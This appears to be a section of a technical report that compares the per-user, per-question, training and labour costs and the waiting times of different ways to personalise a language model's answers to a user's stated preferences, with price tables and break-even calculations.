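Augenstein and colleagues divide the work of personalising a model into three phases: what a developer does once for all users, what the system does once for each user, and what it does for each question. Their comparison gives rankings, not measured times. Putting a user's texts in the prompt takes almost no work per user but gives the slowest answers. Training an adapter for each user takes the most work per user and gives the fastest answers. A hypernetwork takes the most computing at the start, but then produces each adapter with little work, and answers are as fast as with individually trained adapters.

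The table extends this division to the other strategies. The second column includes human work.

| Strategy | Once for everyone | Once per user | On every question | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | Nothing | Nothing | The whole history | Time to read the history |
| Reminder or worked examples | Writing and testing the prompt | Nothing | The history, the added text and sometimes a longer answer | Slightly longer |
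| Retrieval | Building the search | Indexing past turns | A search, then the retrieved turns with or without the history | A short search first |
| Self-critique | Writing and testing the prompts | Nothing | Three model calls | All three calls in turn |
| Written memory | Designing and testing the note-writing steps | Writing and updating the notes | The notes, with or without the history | Short if the notes replace the history |
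| Shared fine-tuning | Training data and a training run | Nothing | The whole history | Same as unaided |
| Per-user adapter | Training on the common task | Training and storing the adapter | The question alone | Shortest |
| Hypernetwork | A larger training run | Generating and storing the adapter | The question alone | Shortest |

A one-time cost falls per user as the number of users grows. A developer who spends $10,000 once pays $10 per user with 1,000 users and one cent per user with a million. Costs that recur for each new user don't shrink this way, and the developer wastes that money on people who sign up and ask almost nothing.

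Augenstein and colleagues consider per-user training impractical on phones. High-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of memory for everything they run, one on-device model takes up 3.2 GB even when compressed, and training needs far more memory than answering. However, Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on a smartphone. The hypernetwork adds 14 million to 110 million weights, which the phone can delete after generating the adapter.

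### What one question costs

Guo and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used on RealPref, with histories of about 142,000 tokens. The table gives their averages, with output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last two columns convert these counts to dollars at the prices of a different model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists these prices as $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached input tokens.

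| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with the history cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 146,927 | 638 | 30.0 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Reminder | 146,962 | 931 | 30.3 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Worked examples | 149,046 | 1,193 | 31.0 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Retrieval added to the history | 148,159 | 877 | 30.5 cents | 2.6 cents |

Without caching, the history makes up about 98 per cent of the cost of an unaided answer, so the choice of method hardly affects the total. The reminder adds 1 per cent, nearly all of it from longer answers. Its 35 extra input tokens cost less than a hundredth of a cent, while the 293 extra output tokens cost about 0.3 cents. The increase in output depends on the model. GPT-5 mini wrote 935 tokens on average without the reminder and 939 with it, perhaps because it already used many preferences without being reminded.

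Caching changes the comparison because the provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and charges much less when a later request begins with the same text. Once the history is in the cache, a reminder adds 14 per cent to the cost of a question and worked examples add 46 per cent, although each increase is still a cent or less.

If the application inserts retrieved turns or updated notes before the history, the start of the prompt changes and the provider has to process the history again at full price. Text that changes with each question should therefore come last. Worked examples are the same for everyone, so they are cheapest at the beginning, where all users can share one cached copy. But moving them further from the question may change how well they work.

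Self-critique uses the history in three calls, which costs about 88 cents at the same prices without caching. With caching, storing the history on the first call costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it on each of the other two costs a twentieth of the normal price, so the total is about 40 cents.

Retrieval saves money only if the retrieved turns replace the history. On RealPref, the retrieved turns and their instructions took up about 1,200 tokens, or a quarter of a cent per question. On HorizonBench, however, replacing the history with retrieved turns lowered every model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues ran the embedding model on their own computers, so the token counts don't include the search. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a hosted file search at $2.50 per 1,000 searches, which would add another quarter of a cent per question.

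Very long histories can also cost more per token. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), the model's price for all input tokens doubles when a request has more than 272,000 of them. A history of 400,000 tokens, the average in *PersonaMem-v3*, would cost $6.40 per question without caching. The same history would cost $3.20 with Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same base input price, because Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge, according to the company's *Pricing*.

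Models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to use, because they write different amounts for the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But OpenAI estimated that Astra cost about 5 per cent as much per task as Fable on one benchmark of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This is OpenAI's own estimate, and it ran the two models at different reasoning settings, but the gap shows how much output length can affect the cost of a task.

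### When a written memory pays for itself

The trained memory in *PersonaMem-v2* replaces a 32,000-token history with about 2,000 tokens of notes, but this 16-fold reduction does not include the computation needed to write the notes.

The system writes them in eight updates. Together these read the 32,000 tokens of history and up to 2,000 tokens of earlier notes each time, or about 48,000 tokens in all. Each update also writes up to 2,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000. The number of questions needed to recover the cost is

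N = (tokens read + ρ × tokens written) / (κ × tokens saved per question)

Here ρ is the price of output divided by the price of input, and κ is the fraction of the normal input price that the developer pays to read the history. Without caching, κ is 1.

If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, writing the notes costs as much as 48,000 + 5 × 16,000 = 128,000 input tokens. Each question answered from the notes saves 30,000 tokens, so the notes save money overall from the fifth question on. For a user who asks only one question, writing the notes and answering from them costs about four times as much as reading the full history. After 100 questions, the total cost with notes is about a tenth of the cost of reading the full history each time, and it approaches a sixteenth only after many more.

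At current prices, the fivefold ratio holds for every model in the table below and for Gemini 4 Argon, which has cost $4 for input and $20 for output since December 1, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). The discount for cached input varies much more. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the saving per question would fall to the equivalent of 3,000 tokens and break-even would move to the 43rd question. Several leading models now have larger discounts. The prices for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and all prices are per million tokens.

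| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Break-even if the history is always cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 43rd question |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 86th question |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 86th question |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 86th question |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 171st question |

The last column makes notes look worse than they usually are, because keeping a history in the cache costs money. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. If a user comes back the next day, the cache will usually have expired.

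Suppose a user asks ten questions a day in one sitting, without long pauses. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the history has to be stored again on the first question of each sitting, so using notes saves the equivalent of 37,500 tokens on that question and 1,500 on each of the other nine. The savings cover the cost of the notes by the 21st question, or by the 24th with Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who asks one question a day gets no benefit from caching and breaks even on the fifth question.

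A developer can also cut the cost of the notes by having a cheaper model write them. At list prices, writing them with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $1.02, and using them saves 24 cents per uncached question. GPT-6.2 Sol can write the same amount for 26 cents. Since the notes aren't needed immediately, the developer could also use batch processing, which is slower but half the price. If that discount applies to Sol, the notes cost 13 cents and pay for themselves on the first uncached question that Astra answers from them. Earlier experiments found that models can use one another's notes, but nobody has tested Astra with notes written by Sol.

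However, models that reason before they write add to the cost, because companies charge for the extra tokens as output. The notes also need an update for every 4,000 new tokens of conversation, and each update costs about as much as 16,000 input tokens. Using the notes instead of an uncached 32,000-token history saves more than that on a single question, but if the history is cached at a twentieth of the input price, it takes 11 questions to recover the cost of an update.

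### What a training run costs

The training in *PersonaMem-v2* used eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI data centres. Renting eight of them for a week (1,344 chip-hours) at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $4,000. That is about $4 per user for a service with 1,000 users, and less than half a cent per user for one with a million. Even if the run cost ten times as much, the larger service would pay only about four cents per user.

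OpenAI's published rates give another estimate for the supervised stage, which had 300 steps of 64 examples each. Those 19,200 examples, at up to 32,000 tokens each, contain at most 614 million tokens. OpenAI charges $5 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $25 for GPT-4.1, so the stage would cost up to $3,100 with GPT-4.1 mini or $15,400 with GPT-4.1. One pass through 800 shorter conversations of 3,000 tokens each, roughly what 80 per cent of PrefEval's topics would provide, would cost $12 or $60.

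Reinforcement learning adds costs that a price per training token doesn't include. In *PersonaMem-v2*, the model wrote about 128,000 answers during this stage, and scoring the free-form ones took roughly 77,000 judge calls. Generating the data added to the cost, because GPT-5 must have written more than 80,000 questions to leave 25,000 after filtering.

Shared fine-tuning doesn't shorten the history, so it lowers the cost per question only if it lets a cheaper model replace an expensive one. Reading 32,000 uncached tokens costs 25.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.6 cents with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. At that difference, $3,100 of training would pay for itself after about 13,500 questions across all users. This assumes the smaller model's answers are good enough, which a developer would have to test.

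The cost of per-user training grows with the number of users. If training an adapter took one minute on one rented chip, it would cost five cents at the same assumed rate, or $50,000 for a million users. The developer would pay another five cents each time it retrained an adapter, plus the cost of storing the adapters.

A developer can pay for training up front with a hypernetwork instead of training a separate adapter for each user. In Augenstein and colleagues' experiments, this training typically took several hours on clusters of 32 to 128 chips. A large service can spread that cost over its users, but a service with a few hundred users may find it cheaper to train their adapters separately.

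### Which models customers can fine-tune

Lack of access rules out fine-tuning for many developers, whatever the price. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing users can continue training for the coming months, and their fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI's fine-tuning price list covers only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, and TrustList lists fine-tuning as unsupported on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's public price list doesn't include fine-tuning, although the company negotiates custom terms with large customers.

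A developer who wants to start fine-tuning now will therefore probably need an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, such as Qwen3-4B. Adapters and steering vectors also require one unless the provider supports them. Running an open model also means renting or buying chips, which cost money even when idle. Customers of closed models can use prompts, retrieval and written memory, but they depend on the provider for any training that improves preference use. If the provider trains its model this way, its customers benefit without paying for a separate training run.

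### Waiting time

How long a user waits depends on how much text the model reads, how much it writes, and how many steps must finish before it answers. A model writes one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer to finish. A reminder made DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer 46 per cent longer. Self-critique also delays the start of the useful answer, because the model must first write a draft and a critique.

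With written memory, the slow work can happen between conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* suggests updating the notes offline, so that the user waits only for an answer from a short prompt. But if the update doesn't finish before the next conversation, the assistant may recommend a jazz club to someone who ruled out jazz clubs an hour earlier.

Developers can also pay more for faster responses or less for slower ones. Anthropic's fast mode makes Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. OpenAI charges 30 per cent less for requests that can wait up to two hours and 40 per cent less for those that can wait up to eight. Waiting would suit note-writing but not a question about tonight's plans.

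### Human labour

At an assumed $100 per hour, one engineer's 40-hour week costs $4,000, as much as the week of rented chips. The cost of labor can therefore determine which strategy is cheapest, especially for a small service.

A reminder takes minutes to write, but testing it properly takes longer. The developer needs some questions that depend on a preference and others where the preference shouldn't affect the answer, and has to repeat the test for each new model. Every other strategy needs the same test questions. Retrieval and written memory also need someone to build and maintain the search, the storage and a way to delete a user's data. Fine-tuning needs people to design the training examples, check the judge and look for new failures after training.

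Users may also have to write a profile, correct a mistaken note or repeat that they don't like jazz. A developer's token bill doesn't include this work, so a method that looks cheap may leave more of it to the user.
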